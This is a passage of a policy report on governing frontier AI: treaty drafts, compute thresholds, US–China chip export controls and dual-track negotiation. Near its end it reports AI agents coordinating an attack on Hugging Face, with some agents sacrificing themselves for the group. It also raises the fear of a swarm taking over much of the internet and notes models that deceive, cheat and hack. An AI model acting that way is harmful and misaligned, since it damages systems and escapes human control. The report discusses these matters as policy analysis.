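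Belfield thinks AI may be easier to control in this way than nuclear technology. Each product that nuclear suppliers control has between six and 59 manufacturers worldwide, whereas many steps in the AI supply chain depend on one to three companies. But Belfield accepts that the case would be much weaker if progress stopped depending on ever more compute, or if developers could train frontier models across many scattered sites.

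Access to chips could let a treaty work with less reliable inspections. Suppose each member in the earlier prisoner's dilemma also received chip access worth 3, which it would lose if caught cheating. The chance of detection needed to deter cheating would fall from 20% to 14%. With the larger prize for a lone winner, it would fall from 66% to 56%, so inspectors would still need to catch most cheats.

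The reward would also be least valuable to the most important countries, since the United States already has access to the best chips and China is building its own supply chain. Like the NPT, Belfield's plan is better suited to controlling who joins the leaders than to making the leaders stop. Belfield also proposes that the United States and its allies train frontier models together, leaving agreements with adversaries until the last phase. Chinese officials would probably see this as a plan to keep them behind.

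Other countries could object as well. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* notes that a "club" of advanced states could deepen global inequality, a criticism that people also make of the nuclear regime. An AI agency would also need time to develop. NPT members could assign inspections to the IAEA, which governments had founded in 1957, but negotiators on AI would have to build a new organisation.

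### A draft ban on superintelligence

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) has drafted the most complete agreement modelled on these treaties. It published *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* in November 2025, and a revised version appeared in the proceedings of an AI safety conference in July 2026. MIRI thinks that building superintelligence with current methods would probably cause human extinction. It wants governments to stop the development of superintelligence, potentially for decades, while allowing people to use existing AI systems.

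The draft has 15 articles, and its main limits depend on training compute.

| Training compute (operations) | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² | No approval needed |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ | American and Chinese inspectors must approve and monitor the training |
| Above 10²⁴ | Banned, with possible exceptions for safe uses such as medicine |

A separate limit of 10²³ applies to further training of existing models. The drafters included it because developers have published many powerful models that nobody can take back.

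These limits are strict. The trillion-parameter model in the first section needed 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations, 120 times the ban's threshold. By mid-2025 developers had already trained between 50 and 100 models above 10²⁴. The drafters chose a low figure because nobody can predict how much compute will produce a dangerous model, and because better algorithms will produce more capable models with the same compute. They point out that states have agreed to go below existing levels before, as when the great powers scrapped dozens of large warships under the 1922 Washington Naval Treaty.

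To prevent secret training, governments would have 120 days to register every group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s and move it to a monitored site. Owners could keep the chips and use them for permitted work. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025 and would take about two years to perform 10²⁴ operations. But the drafters admit that groups of fewer than 100 chips may be quite difficult to find, so inspectors would struggle to enforce the rule for groups that small.

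The draft also bans some AI research, which is its most controversial part. Scientists could not work on substantially better ways to train general-purpose AI, on training methods that avoid monitored sites, or on more efficient AI chips. The drafters dislike this ban but think a compute limit would fail without it. If the compute needed to train a model of a given ability keeps falling by two-thirds a year, the historical rate they cite, a training run that takes 16 chips two years today would take the same chips nine days in four years. Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, may have cut the compute needed by a factor of seven.

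Governments would enforce the research ban through interviews, protection for whistleblowers, auditors inside some organisations and checks on where researchers work. The drafters estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, of whom a few hundred may be critical. Such controls have precedents. Since 1946, the United States has treated nuclear weapons designs as secret from the moment anyone thinks of them, and from 1994 an international centre paid former Soviet weapons scientists to do peaceful work. But the drafters concede that a few researchers with ordinary computers might escape notice, so this part of the agreement would be closer to the BWC than to the NPT.

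### Who decides, and what happens to violators

The United States and China would form the executive council that runs the agreement, and both would have to approve its decisions. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a related version that If Anyone Builds It published to accompany a book on superintelligence, has a council of 15 countries that decides most matters by majority vote. Two members can act faster than 15, and the two-country version better reflects who holds power over AI, but it would require other governments to accept rules they could not change.

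The two-country council also has a serious flaw in that either government could block a short-notice inspection of a suspicious site on its own territory, because such inspections need the consent of both members. Baruch had tried to avoid this kind of veto, and under the CWC a suspected country cannot block an inspection by itself. MIRI's drafters expect American and Chinese intelligence agencies to investigate independently, and a refusal would look suspicious. But the side that suspected cheating might then have to choose between ignoring it and abandoning the agreement.

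If the council found a violation, it could demand more monitoring, order the country to give up AI hardware or call for sanctions. As a last resort, members could sabotage, seize or bomb facilities being used to develop superintelligence, even in countries outside the agreement, and other members would agree not to retaliate. A country that wanted to leave would have to give a year's notice and surrender or disable its large groups of chips.

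The drafters cite the Stuxnet computer attack on Iran's uranium centrifuges, the bombing of Iraq in 1998 and the Israeli and American strikes on Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, all against countries without nuclear weapons. After North Korea's first nuclear test, other states imposed sanctions but did not bomb the test site. The threat of force might deter a small country from building superintelligence, but an American attack on a Chinese data centre, or the reverse, could start a nuclear war. The United States and China would therefore have to rely mainly on each other's interest in keeping the agreement.

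The proposal cites precedents as evidence that governments can adopt such measures, not that the measures will work. It also lists the plan's drawbacks. People would go without useful AI, the United States would give up its lead, inspections might leak secrets, and companies and financial markets would suffer. Governments could also abuse their new powers to track chips and researchers. The proposal argues that without an agreement, one to ten people might control superintelligence, which would be a greater danger to freedom. That argument will persuade only people who think superintelligence could arrive fairly soon.

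Their confidence that the agreement would work also depends on when it starts. In August 2025 they thought existing models could not do much to advance AI research by themselves, so governments could concentrate on training and leave most uses alone. A limit on training will achieve less as AI systems become able to do more of the research.

### A pause that depends on test results

Scholefield and colleagues propose a Conditional AI Safety Treaty, under which AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models, would set a compute threshold. Developers would have to let auditors examine any model above it during training, as well as their security and management. Development could continue unless the institutes judged that a model posed an unacceptable risk, through misuse or loss of control. Governments would then have to make the developer pause.

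The two treaties differ in where they place the burden of proof. MIRI's draft bans large training runs until governments are satisfied that AI can be developed safely, while the conditional treaty lets developers carry on unless the institutes object. Governments could sign the conditional treaty more easily, because it would require little of them at first, and even people who disagree about the danger could agree to investigate it. It would also avoid a ban if the danger proved smaller than MIRI expects.

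The weakness is that nobody yet knows how to make valid, reliable and comprehensive tests, as Scholefield and colleagues acknowledge. They quote the British institute's view that its tests cannot certify a system as safe. A poor result is also hard to interpret, because a model that answers difficult biology questions may still be unable to help a novice make a weapon. They suggest that institutes could also ask developers for a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the risks are below an agreed level.

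MIRI's drafters object that waiting for a warning could be fatal. Once a dangerous model existed, governments would have to control its use as well as the training of new ones. Some AI companies hope that advanced systems will solve the safety problems, in which case a short pause might be enough. The drafters reply that early systems may be too weak or too untrustworthy to do so.

A conditional pause could also be politically hardest when it was most needed. An institute would have to stop a model after its developer had spent billions of dollars on it, and perhaps when the model seemed likely to provide a decisive lead. Institutes may have full access only to models from their own country, so Beijing would have to trust an American institute to report that an American model was dangerous. Scholefield and colleagues recommend international inspections to reduce suspicion, but governments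 would remain responsible for ordering the pause. They could make the pause more credible by agreeing in advance which test results would trigger it and by letting foreign experts watch the tests.

Researchers who want thresholds disagree widely about where to set them. In the international proposals that Scholefield and colleagues review, regulation starts at thresholds from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ operations, a ten-thousandfold range. Scholefield and colleagues' own proposed treaty leaves the number to the institutes, which could adjust it as algorithms improved but might face pressure to raise it.

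### Reaching an agreement in stages

The most common objection to MIRI's plan is that governments do not want it. MIRI's *Summary* replies that policies often lack political support until a crisis, a near miss or a change in public opinion suddenly provides it. MIRI also describes a gradual path. The United States and China would start by promising not to use AI to attack critical infrastructure and by tracking their own chips. They would then open secure communication channels, tell each other about their most important AI systems and give notice of major training runs. They would test ways to verify limits and negotiate a ban only after these steps.

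Washington and Beijing have made a small start on these steps by agreeing to hold a dialogue and create an incident channel. They have not promised to give notice of training runs or to keep AI out of attacks on infrastructure. Either promise would be a useful next step and would not require them to accept MIRI's view of superintelligence.

A gradual approach has worked before. In 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but left out underground tests because they were harder to detect. The Montreal Protocol also began with a partial cut in ozone-depleting chemicals, which negotiators tightened as substitutes improved. But underground nuclear tests continued for decades, and AI developers could make a lot of progress while governments were still on the early stages. The drafters accept this risk for lack of a better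 option. They describe their stages as one possible path and give no dates for them.

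## Export controls as a model and as an obstacle

Export controls are government rules that restrict the sale or transfer of a technology abroad. They can limit a rival's AI development without the rival's consent. Unlike the parties to a treaty, who restrain themselves, the members of an export regime deny a technology to others and usually keep it for themselves. These suppliers can act quickly because they only have to agree with each other. But the country they target has promised nothing, so it is free to smuggle, copy or invent what it cannot buy, and the controls do not limit the suppliers' own AI development.

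### Three suppliers' clubs

| Regime | Members | What it covers | Who decides on a sale |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoCom (1950–1994) | 17 by the end, including the United States, most of its NATO allies and Japan | Arms, nuclear goods and advanced industrial goods for communist countries | Any member could veto another's request for an exception |
| Nuclear Suppliers Group (since the 1970s) | 48, including Russia and China | Nuclear goods, and ordinary goods useful for making bombs | Each government, under shared guidelines |
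| Wassenaar Arrangement (since 1996) | 42, including Russia but not China | Conventional arms, and civilian goods with military uses | Each government, at its own discretion |

CoCom, the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, was the strictest of the export control regimes. Its members kept common lists of restricted goods, and a government had to ask the committee in Paris before letting a company sell a listed item. But CoCom had no treaty or inspectors, so each member enforced the lists under its own laws. In the early 1980s the Japanese company Toshiba Machine lied on its export documents and sold the Soviet Union machine tools for shaping submarine propellers. The members also quarrelled over trade. From 1952 they restricted exports to China more tightly than exports to the Soviet Union, until Britain dropped the extra restrictions in 1957 and others followed.

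The Nuclear Suppliers Group formed after India tested a bomb in 1974 with plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied. Its members agree on guidelines by consensus but issue their own licences. A government that refuses a sale tells the others, which are expected to consult it before approving a similar one. Members also make most nuclear sales conditional on IAEA inspections. Of the three regimes, this is the best model for AI, because a buyer can gain access by behaving in a way that someone else can check. But powerful members can obtain exceptions. In 2008 the group exempted India, which had never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, after pressure from the United States.

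The Wassenaar Arrangement, which replaced CoCom, does not let members veto each other's sales as CoCom did. Members must still agree unanimously to change the lists of controlled goods, which has been difficult since Russia, a member, invaded Ukraine in 2022. Taiwan, where TSMC is based, is not a member. The United States has therefore controlled AI chips through national rules and pressure on individual suppliers.

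### American controls from 2022 to 2025

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces these export controls. In October 2022 it began requiring licences to sell China the most advanced AI chips and the tools for making them. Nvidia responded by designing slower chips that fell just within the limits, and BIS tightened the limits a year later. BIS said it aimed to restrict China's ability to buy advanced chips and to manufacture those critical for military advantage.

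In December 2024 BIS added high-bandwidth memory and more chipmaking equipment to its export controls. It also claimed authority over more goods made outside the United States, according to Covington's *US Department of Commerce Strengthens Export Controls* (2024). American law can apply to a chip made in Taiwan because the factory uses American technology. The following month BIS told chip factories and packaging firms to investigate their customers (*Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits*, 2025). These firms must presume that an advanced processor is meant for an AI data centre unless they can show otherwise.

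The AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration issued in its last days in January 2025, was much broader. It divided the world into tiers, with easy access for close allies, limits for most countries and a near-ban for China and other adversaries. It would also have controlled exports of the trained parameters of some advanced models. Companies and allied governments protested, and in May the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. Replacing the rule took 18 months. In that time, billions of dollars' worth of restricted Nvidia chips went to data centres used by Chinese AI companies, according to Reuters' *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026).

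### Licences for sales to China

On 8 December 2025, Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China its H200, a chip one generation behind its best, in exchange for a 25% fee to the US government (JD Supra). BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put this into effect in January. Officials used to reject applications for such sales by default, but now review each one individually.

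The conditions limit China and Macau together to half as many chips of a given model as American customers have received. The seller must show that American orders will not suffer, and must list any remote users from China and seven other places, including Russia and Iran. An independent laboratory in the United States must test samples from each shipment, and the buyer must screen its own customers. The chips pass through the United States on their way from Taiwan, so Washington collects its 25% as an import tariff.

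In July 2026, Commerce Department official Jeffrey Kessler told Congress that only a "very small quantity" of Nvidia's H200 chips had reached mainland China and Hong Kong (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*). *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reported that ByteDance and Tencent received their first deliveries in August under China's own import licences, but that most of each company's American allowance of up to 100,000 chips had to stay outside the mainland.

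By November, Beijing was restricting China's imports of Nvidia chips more tightly than Washington was. Nvidia said it had sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter ending on 25 October and was no longer shipping them, but did not explain why. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports that about 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong because Beijing had withheld approval for large-scale imports, and that several big internet companies had obtained only about 10,000 each. The figures are hard to reconcile, since $2.4 billion would buy only about 80,000 chips at $30,000 each. Even so, Chinese policy now explains part of China's chip shortage.

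On 19 November Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, used his legal powers to publish the licence records, as announced in the committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority* (2026). CNA's *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026) reports that officials had approved the sales in six months, some to companies the Pentagon lists as linked to China's armed forces.

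### The rule of November 2026

Three days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, the administration announced a rule restricting China's ability to rent advanced chips that it cannot buy. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires anyone sending advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world to get a licence if they know that the data centre will provide a "significant volume" of computing power to companies based in China, Macau or other countries under an American arms embargo. Data centres that already do so have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. The rule exempts systems that recommend products or posts on shopping sites and social media.

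Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the licensing threshold as 12 million units of total processing performance, which multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it handles. One H100 scores about 15,800, so a Chinese company could rent about 760 of them before the data centre needed a licence. At 40% of peak speed, those chips would take about a year to perform 10²⁵ operations, the threshold in the EU's AI Act. BIS counts linked data centres together, but a company could still rent small amounts from many unconnected sites. That would be more useful for running models for customers than for training one large model.

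The rule also requires licences for sending advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk of diversion. American companies that meet reporting requirements are exempt. Countries that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions. At the same time, BIS formally repealed the AI Diffusion Rule, including its controls on model parameters.

### The other suppliers

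The United States could not have restricted China's chipmaking on its own. The Netherlands has never let ASML ship its most advanced lithography machines to China, and in 2023 it began to require licences for some older ones. Japan restricted exports of 23 kinds of chipmaking equipment the same year. Neither government named China in its rules. Both countries have companies that earn a lot in China, and American officials spent months persuading the two governments to adopt controls.

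Taiwan's importance became clear in 2024, when researchers found processors made by TSMC inside the Ascend 910B, an AI chip from the Chinese company Huawei. Washington had barred TSMC from supplying Huawei, but an intermediary appears to have placed the order. South Korea matters because Samsung and SK Hynix make most of the world's high-bandwidth memory. Both also own large memory factories in China, so they have something to lose if they displease either Washington or Beijing.

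In December 2025 the United States launched Pax Silica, a group meant to secure the AI supply chain, from minerals to data centres. Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Israel, Britain and Australia were among the first to sign its declaration. The Netherlands and Taiwan took part in the launch meeting but did not sign. India and two Gulf states joined early in 2026.

Pax Silica's members promise to cooperate on investment and to depend less on unreliable suppliers, which mostly means China. The agreement has no common list of forbidden goods and no CoCom-style veto. It could become the basis of a stricter regime, but its members do not yet fully trust each other's enforcement. Singapore was a founding signatory, and less than a year later BIS put it on the list of countries with a high risk of diversion.

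### China's lag in chips

China has much less computing power than the United States. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, updated in November 2026, describes one of China's largest AI data centres, in Inner Mongolia. Epoch AI estimates that its chips, Huawei's Ascend 910B and 910C, provide as much computing power as about 81,000 H100s and draw 170 megawatts. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, also published by Epoch AI in November, estimates that Horinger has about 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2, SpaceX's site in Tennessee. Colossus 2 uses 946 megawatts, so Horinger needs about two and a half times as much electricity for the same amount of computing. China has plenty of electricity but struggles to make chips.

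The main bottleneck is memory. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia has 73 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory as Huawei in 2026, and that this will fall to 11 times in 2028 as Chinese factories produce more. But it expects Nvidia's advantage in computing power per gigabyte of memory to grow from nearly 3 times to 9 times over the same period. Nvidia's total output of computing power would therefore be about 200 times Huawei's in 2026 and 100 times in 2028. The gap between the United States and China is smaller than the gap between the two companies, because China has other chipmakers and Nvidia supplies the whole world.

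Controls probably caused a good part of this lag, since they cover both the memory Huawei lacks and the tools for making it. Loosening them could make a large difference. CFR's *China's AI Chip Deficit* calculates that three million H200s in 2026 would give China more AI computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest. The licences that Mast revealed cover nearly a third of that number. The 600,000 chips in Hong Kong alone have about seven times the computing power of Horinger.

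Chinese developers have another reason to prefer foreign chips. According to Epoch AI's *Why China Isn't About to Leap Ahead of the West on Compute*, the software for domestic chips is unstable and poorly documented. This makes training on them more expensive, but not impossible.

### China's lag in models

China trails the United States by much less in AI models than in chips. Sebastian Raschka calculated from benchmark scores that China's Kimi K3.1 Pro was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models on 3 December (*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, 2026). In October, Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models trailed closed ones by six to seven months in cybersecurity. Neither figure includes the stronger models that American companies have not released, so the true lag is probably longer.

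A country with far fewer chips than its rival can still have models that are nearly as good, because training one model takes only a fraction of a country's computing power. Horinger could perform 10²⁶ operations in about five weeks if all its chips worked together at 40% of the H100's peak speed. Developers also need less compute to follow than to lead. If the compute needed for a capability keeps falling by two-thirds a year, a developer who reaches it six months late needs about 42% less.

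The chip gap matters more for what happens after training. A country with more chips can serve more users, run more AI agents and try more experiments at once. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) predicted that China would match American models that year while the United States kept its advantage in total computing power. The chip gap may also lead to a gap in model quality later. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* notes that GPT-4 took about 25,000 processors to train and cites forecasts that training a model could take millions by 2030.

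### Smuggling and distillation

Some chips reach China illegally. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that smugglers brought in between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. According to Dodge and Hochberg, Singapore charged three men with fraud in February 2025, accusing them of misleading server companies about where machines containing restricted Nvidia chips would go. Since 2024, American investigators have also been examining Megaspeed, a Singapore data centre company that bought large numbers of Nvidia chips, as part of a wider inquiry into diversion, according to *US Tightens Advanced AI Chip Export Restrictions On China* (2026).

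Until November 2026, Chinese companies could often legally rent the same chips abroad. A Reuters review of more than 50 Chinese tender documents, cited by Dodge and Hochberg, found at least 11 organisations seeking access to restricted chips through cloud services.

Distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs, doesn't require smuggled hardware. In September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an "industrial scale", The Next Web reported. The practice is common and not itself illegal, although OpenAI and Anthropic restrict it in their terms of service. In *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026), Reuters quoted an unnamed American official who called distillation the main reason Chinese models had caught up, but two people familiar with Chinese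 developers called it one of several factors.

Nobody outside the companies can settle that dispute, but it affects what chip controls can achieve. A company that distils a rival's model benefits from training the rival paid for. That can keep it close behind the leader, though copying alone is unlikely to put it ahead. Chip licences don't stop distillation, and to do so American companies would have to identify the customers collecting outputs or keep their best models to themselves.

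### Controls as leverage and as a registry

Supporters of export controls argue that they could help produce a treaty. Amodei, for example, wants to keep them in place during negotiations. Washington could offer China chips that it cannot make itself in return for restraint, as in Belfield's proposed Secure Chips Agreement. Epoch AI's projections suggest that this advantage will last until at least 2028.

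The H200 sales count against that argument. Washington offered powerful chips, and Beijing kept most of them out because it wanted Chinese companies to depend less on American technology. The companies want the chips more than their government does, and a treaty needs the government's consent. A threat to cut off supplies is also weak if China is already preparing to do without them. China might value newer chips more, but in the House Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026), committee chairman John Moolenaar says these are "simply not for sale".

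Export licences could also be the start of a chip registry, a list of who owns which chips. Inspectors would need one to check a cap on training compute. Each licence application already gives American officials the number of chips, the buyer's name and a list of remote users. The November rule makes data centres investigate who owns their customers. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *CAIS AF Submits Recommendations in Response to Administration's AI Action Plan RFI* goes further, proposing that Washington require advanced chips to verify their location and companies to report transfers to it. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that without rules on identifying customers, the US government cannot know how China uses its computing power.

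These records would be useful, but they would cover only part of what a treaty needs. A list of American exports omits Huawei's chips and the millions of chips inside the United States, which Chinese inspectors would want to count. Controls also make some chips harder to find, because people who smuggle chips will not declare them and Chinese companies that switch to domestic chips no longer appear in the American records.

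A registry run by one side may also make the other side suspicious. In July 2025, after members of Congress proposed requiring exported chips to report their location, Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia to explain whether its H20 chip contained a "backdoor". Nvidia denied it. Location checks could also help verify an AI agreement, but Chinese officials first encountered the idea as a way to enforce American export law. A treaty would have a better chance if both countries helped design the system and used it to track their own chips.

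### Controls as containment

The opposing argument is that controls have led Beijing to see talk of AI safety as a way to hold China back. American statements make that view plausible. In the January rule on the H200, BIS cited "the need to maintain the United States' technological superiority" and said its conditions were meant to keep China's computing capabilities from exceeding America's. Moolenaar praised the November rule for protecting "America's lead in the AI race".

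In response to that rule, China's foreign ministry accused Washington of stretching the idea of national security and abusing export controls, and threatened countermeasures, according to *China-US tech tensions flare ahead of Trump-Xi talks* (2026). BIS (2026) stated that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule. Treasury Secretary Bessent also leads the talks with China on AI risks, so Chinese negotiators are discussing shared dangers with the same department that is cutting off their companies' computing power.

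China's motives also draw suspicion. Dodge and Hochberg think that Beijing wants to slow the United States down, and that its proposals for global AI governance are also a way to acquire foreign technology. Both sides' suspicions have some basis, since a limit on AI would affect the two countries' relative positions whatever its intent.

But the controls have not prevented every kind of agreement. China agreed to an incident channel in September 2026 after four years of restrictions, and Xi met Trump in November despite the new rule. The United States and the Soviet Union signed several arms treaties while CoCom was in force. Those treaties mostly covered weapons that both sides already had in large numbers, and CoCom did not stop the Soviet Union from building them.

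Export controls are a greater obstacle to a cap on training compute than to an agreement against AI-designed pathogens. If China accepted the same cap as the United States while controls continued, American companies would still have many more chips for running models and for research that the cap allowed. Chinese officials could reasonably ask why they should give up large training runs, one of the few things they can still do with a limited supply of chips. Both countries could benefit from a pathogen agreement even if one had fewer chips.

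### What each side has asked for and offered

China's broadest request is for the restrictions to end, and Xi's call in September for the two countries to stop guarding against one another fits that position. The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that Chinese officials also wanted a narrower concession, looser controls on high-bandwidth memory, as part of a trade deal. This request is more revealing because memory would help Huawei make its own chips, whereas finished Nvidia chips would keep Chinese companies dependent on an American supplier.

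Washington has been willing to trade some controls, but for money and minerals. In August 2025 it let Nvidia sell the weaker H20 in return for 15% of the revenue, and it similarly allowed sales of the H200 for a 25% charge. That autumn it suspended for a year a rule that extended its restrictions to companies at least half-owned by blacklisted firms, and China suspended new controls on rare earths, metals that manufacturers need for magnets and electronics. BigGo Finance reported that the Shenzhen summit brought no breakthrough on chips or rare earths.

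Neither Washington nor Beijing has publicly proposed the trade that an AI treaty might need: access to technology in return for restraint that the other side can verify. They would find it hard to agree on which technology to include. Washington would prefer to offer finished chips, which it can count and stop supplying. Beijing has left hundreds of thousands of these chips in Hong Kong, and would probably ask for memory or chipmaking tools, which it could use to make chips that no foreign supplier could count.

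## The dual-track approach of competing while negotiating

In a dual-track approach, a state negotiates limits with its rival while still competing with it. The approach is meant to produce the kind of exchange that Washington and Beijing have not yet proposed. The competition should give the rival a reason to want a deal, and protect the state if they don't reach one.

Pure deterrence has no negotiating track, because a government threatens to retaliate if its rival takes a certain action but offers nothing if the rival holds back. Under unilateral restraint, a government holds back without asking for anything in return. "Track 2" talks sound similar to the dual-track approach, but they are conversations between unofficial experts, such as the dialogue that Brookings and Tsinghua run. The experts can explore ideas that officials cannot yet discuss, but they cannot commit a government to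 anything.

The United States and China already compete and talk, but their talks have so far covered warnings and testing methods. These talks are at most preparation for a negotiation about limits.

### NATO's decision of December 1979

The best-known dual-track policy is NATO's response to the SS-20, a mobile missile with three nuclear warheads that the Soviet Union was deploying in the late 1970s. The SS-20 could reach any city in Western Europe, and the United States had no comparable missiles there. On 12 December 1979, NATO ministers agreed to place 572 American nuclear missiles in five European countries, starting in 1983, with 108 Pershing II ballistic missiles and 464 slower cruise missiles. They also offered to negotiate, and said they would reconsider how many missiles they needed in light of the results. Moscow had about four years to make a deal before deployment began.

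For most of that time the policy seemed to be failing. Formal talks did not begin until November 1981, when President Ronald Reagan offered to cancel the deployment if the Soviet Union scrapped all its SS-20s and some older missiles. Many people suspected he had picked an offer Moscow was bound to refuse, and Moscow did refuse it. In July 1982 the two chief negotiators worked out a compromise during a walk in the woods near Geneva, with 75 launchers each in Europe and no Pershing IIs, but both governments rejected it.

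Many Western Europeans also opposed the missiles, and well over a million people demonstrated against them over one weekend in October 1983. The first missiles arrived in November. The West German parliament voted on the 22nd to go ahead with deployment, and Soviet delegates walked out of the talks the next day.

Talks resumed in March 1985, the month Mikhail Gorbachev took power. In December 1987 he and Reagan signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which banned all their land-based missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. By mid-1991 the Soviet Union had destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States 846. Each country also stationed inspectors outside a missile factory in the other.

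The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty lasted 31 years. The right to inspect expired in 2001. In 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a banned cruise missile, which Russia denied, and in August 2019 the United States withdrew. American officials also complained that China, which had never joined, was building large numbers of missiles in the banned range. An AI agreement between two countries could break down in much the same way if one member cheated after inspections ended or a third country caught up outside the agreement.

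### Why the Soviet Union agreed

Supporters of the 1979 decision say the deployments forced Moscow to negotiate, and there is good evidence that they helped. Before 1979 the United States had no comparable missiles to trade, and Moscow had little reason to scrap its own without getting something in return. As the deployment approached, Soviet offers improved. In December 1982 the Soviet leader, Yuri Andropov, offered to cut the SS-20s in Europe to 162, to match the British and French missiles. Gorbachev compared the Pershing II to a pistol held to his country's head.

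But the deployments did not produce a treaty under the old Soviet leadership. After the walkout, Moscow put more missiles in East Germany and Czechoslovakia. In January 1985, two months before Gorbachev took over, it agreed to resume talks but tied a deal on missiles in Europe to limits on Reagan's planned missile defences. Gorbachev dropped that condition in February 1987. He also gave up a class of shorter-range missiles in which the Soviet Union was well ahead, and accepted inspections that his predecessors had resisted for decades. He wanted to spend less on weapons and have calmer relations with the West while he reformed the economy, and he thought deploying the SS-20 had been a mistake.

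The American missiles were probably necessary for this treaty, but they were clearly not enough. With a different Soviet leader, NATO might have got a partial cut or a long standoff. Nobody can test that, and one case cannot show how often such a policy works.

The deployments also carried risks. In November 1983, as the missiles were arriving, NATO held an exercise called Able Archer that rehearsed the release of nuclear weapons. Some Soviet officials seem to have feared that it was cover for a real attack, though historians disagree about how seriously they took the possibility. A government that competes in order to bargain faces this kind of risk while its rival sees only the competition.

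### An "AI deal" with Beijing

In April 2025, two American writers on AI policy applied the term to AI in *America First Meets Safety First*. Brundage and Werner (2025) called for a "dual-track strategy" in which the United States tries to stay ahead in AI while making safety agreements with China. Miles Brundage used to lead policy research at OpenAI.

Brundage and Werner start from the claim that China will get very powerful AI whatever the United States does. Developers need scale and skilled people. China has the people, and export controls can only delay its access to computing power. Scale also brings diminishing returns, since ten times the compute improves a model by much less than ten times. They conclude that an American monopoly on advanced AI is unrealistic, and that the United States will have to live with a capable rival and might as well reduce the dangers the two countries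 share.

They also think that competition becomes more dangerous if Beijing sees American AI as a threat to Communist Party rule. Chinese leaders might then bring forward an invasion of Taiwan, or merge their AI companies into a national champion. China could also build a data centre of five or ten gigawatts much faster than the United States could. They argue that Washington should reassure Beijing that it does not intend to use AI to undermine the Party's authority, and agree with Beijing on guardrails against catastrophic harm. The two countries could verify these commitments by tracking the use of computing power. They could first try out the methods together, as the United States and the Soviet Union did in 1988 with methods for monitoring nuclear tests.

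Brundage and Werner expected Trump to be more open to a dual-track approach than many people assumed, because he prefers bilateral deals and cares less than his predecessors about defending a liberal international order. They were partly right, since within 18 months his administration had agreed to an AI dialogue and an incident channel but rejected global governance.

The argument about diminishing returns has held up less well. It depends on human researchers setting the pace and on a leader's advantage shrinking as scaling becomes harder. If AI systems do much of the research, a country with more chips can run more of them, and its lead might grow. China would still reach any given capability eventually, but both governments care a great deal whether it does so six months or five years after the United States.

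### Amodei's plan to pace the frontier

Dario Amodei proposed his own version in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), which gives two reasons for slowing down. The first is that AI progress had become drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors. The second is that the agents that attacked Hugging Face had worked together, with individual agents sacrificing themselves for the group's success. Amodei worries that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm could take over much of the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

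He proposes three steps, which need not happen strictly in order.

- **Embedded evaluators.** Each frontier company gives outside experts roughly the access of an employee, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic committed itself to this in September.
- **Coordination among democracies.** Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. They would need help from governments, partly because competition law restricts agreements between rivals.
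- **Global coordination.** Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

The last step is the dual-track part, which Amodei describes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) as seeking coordination with China on safety "while also holding the line on export controls". Amodei also backs three bills in Congress to tighten control over chips, according to Mowshowitz in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026).

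Amodei calls stopping AI development infeasible and undesirable. He wants to use the extra time for research on alignment (making AI systems act as people intend), and thinks that even one or two more years could greatly reduce the danger. In 2023 he saw little point in a pause because researchers could learn little about the risks from the weak models of the time. Researchers can now study models that deceive, cheat and hack.

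In *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China*, Shultz (2026) quotes Amodei's view that any unilateral American slowdown should be "limited by the lead" over authoritarian states. If American companies slowed by more than this lead, Amodei argues, Chinese projects would pull ahead, take the risks that American companies were avoiding, and perhaps dominate democracies with AI-driven drones.

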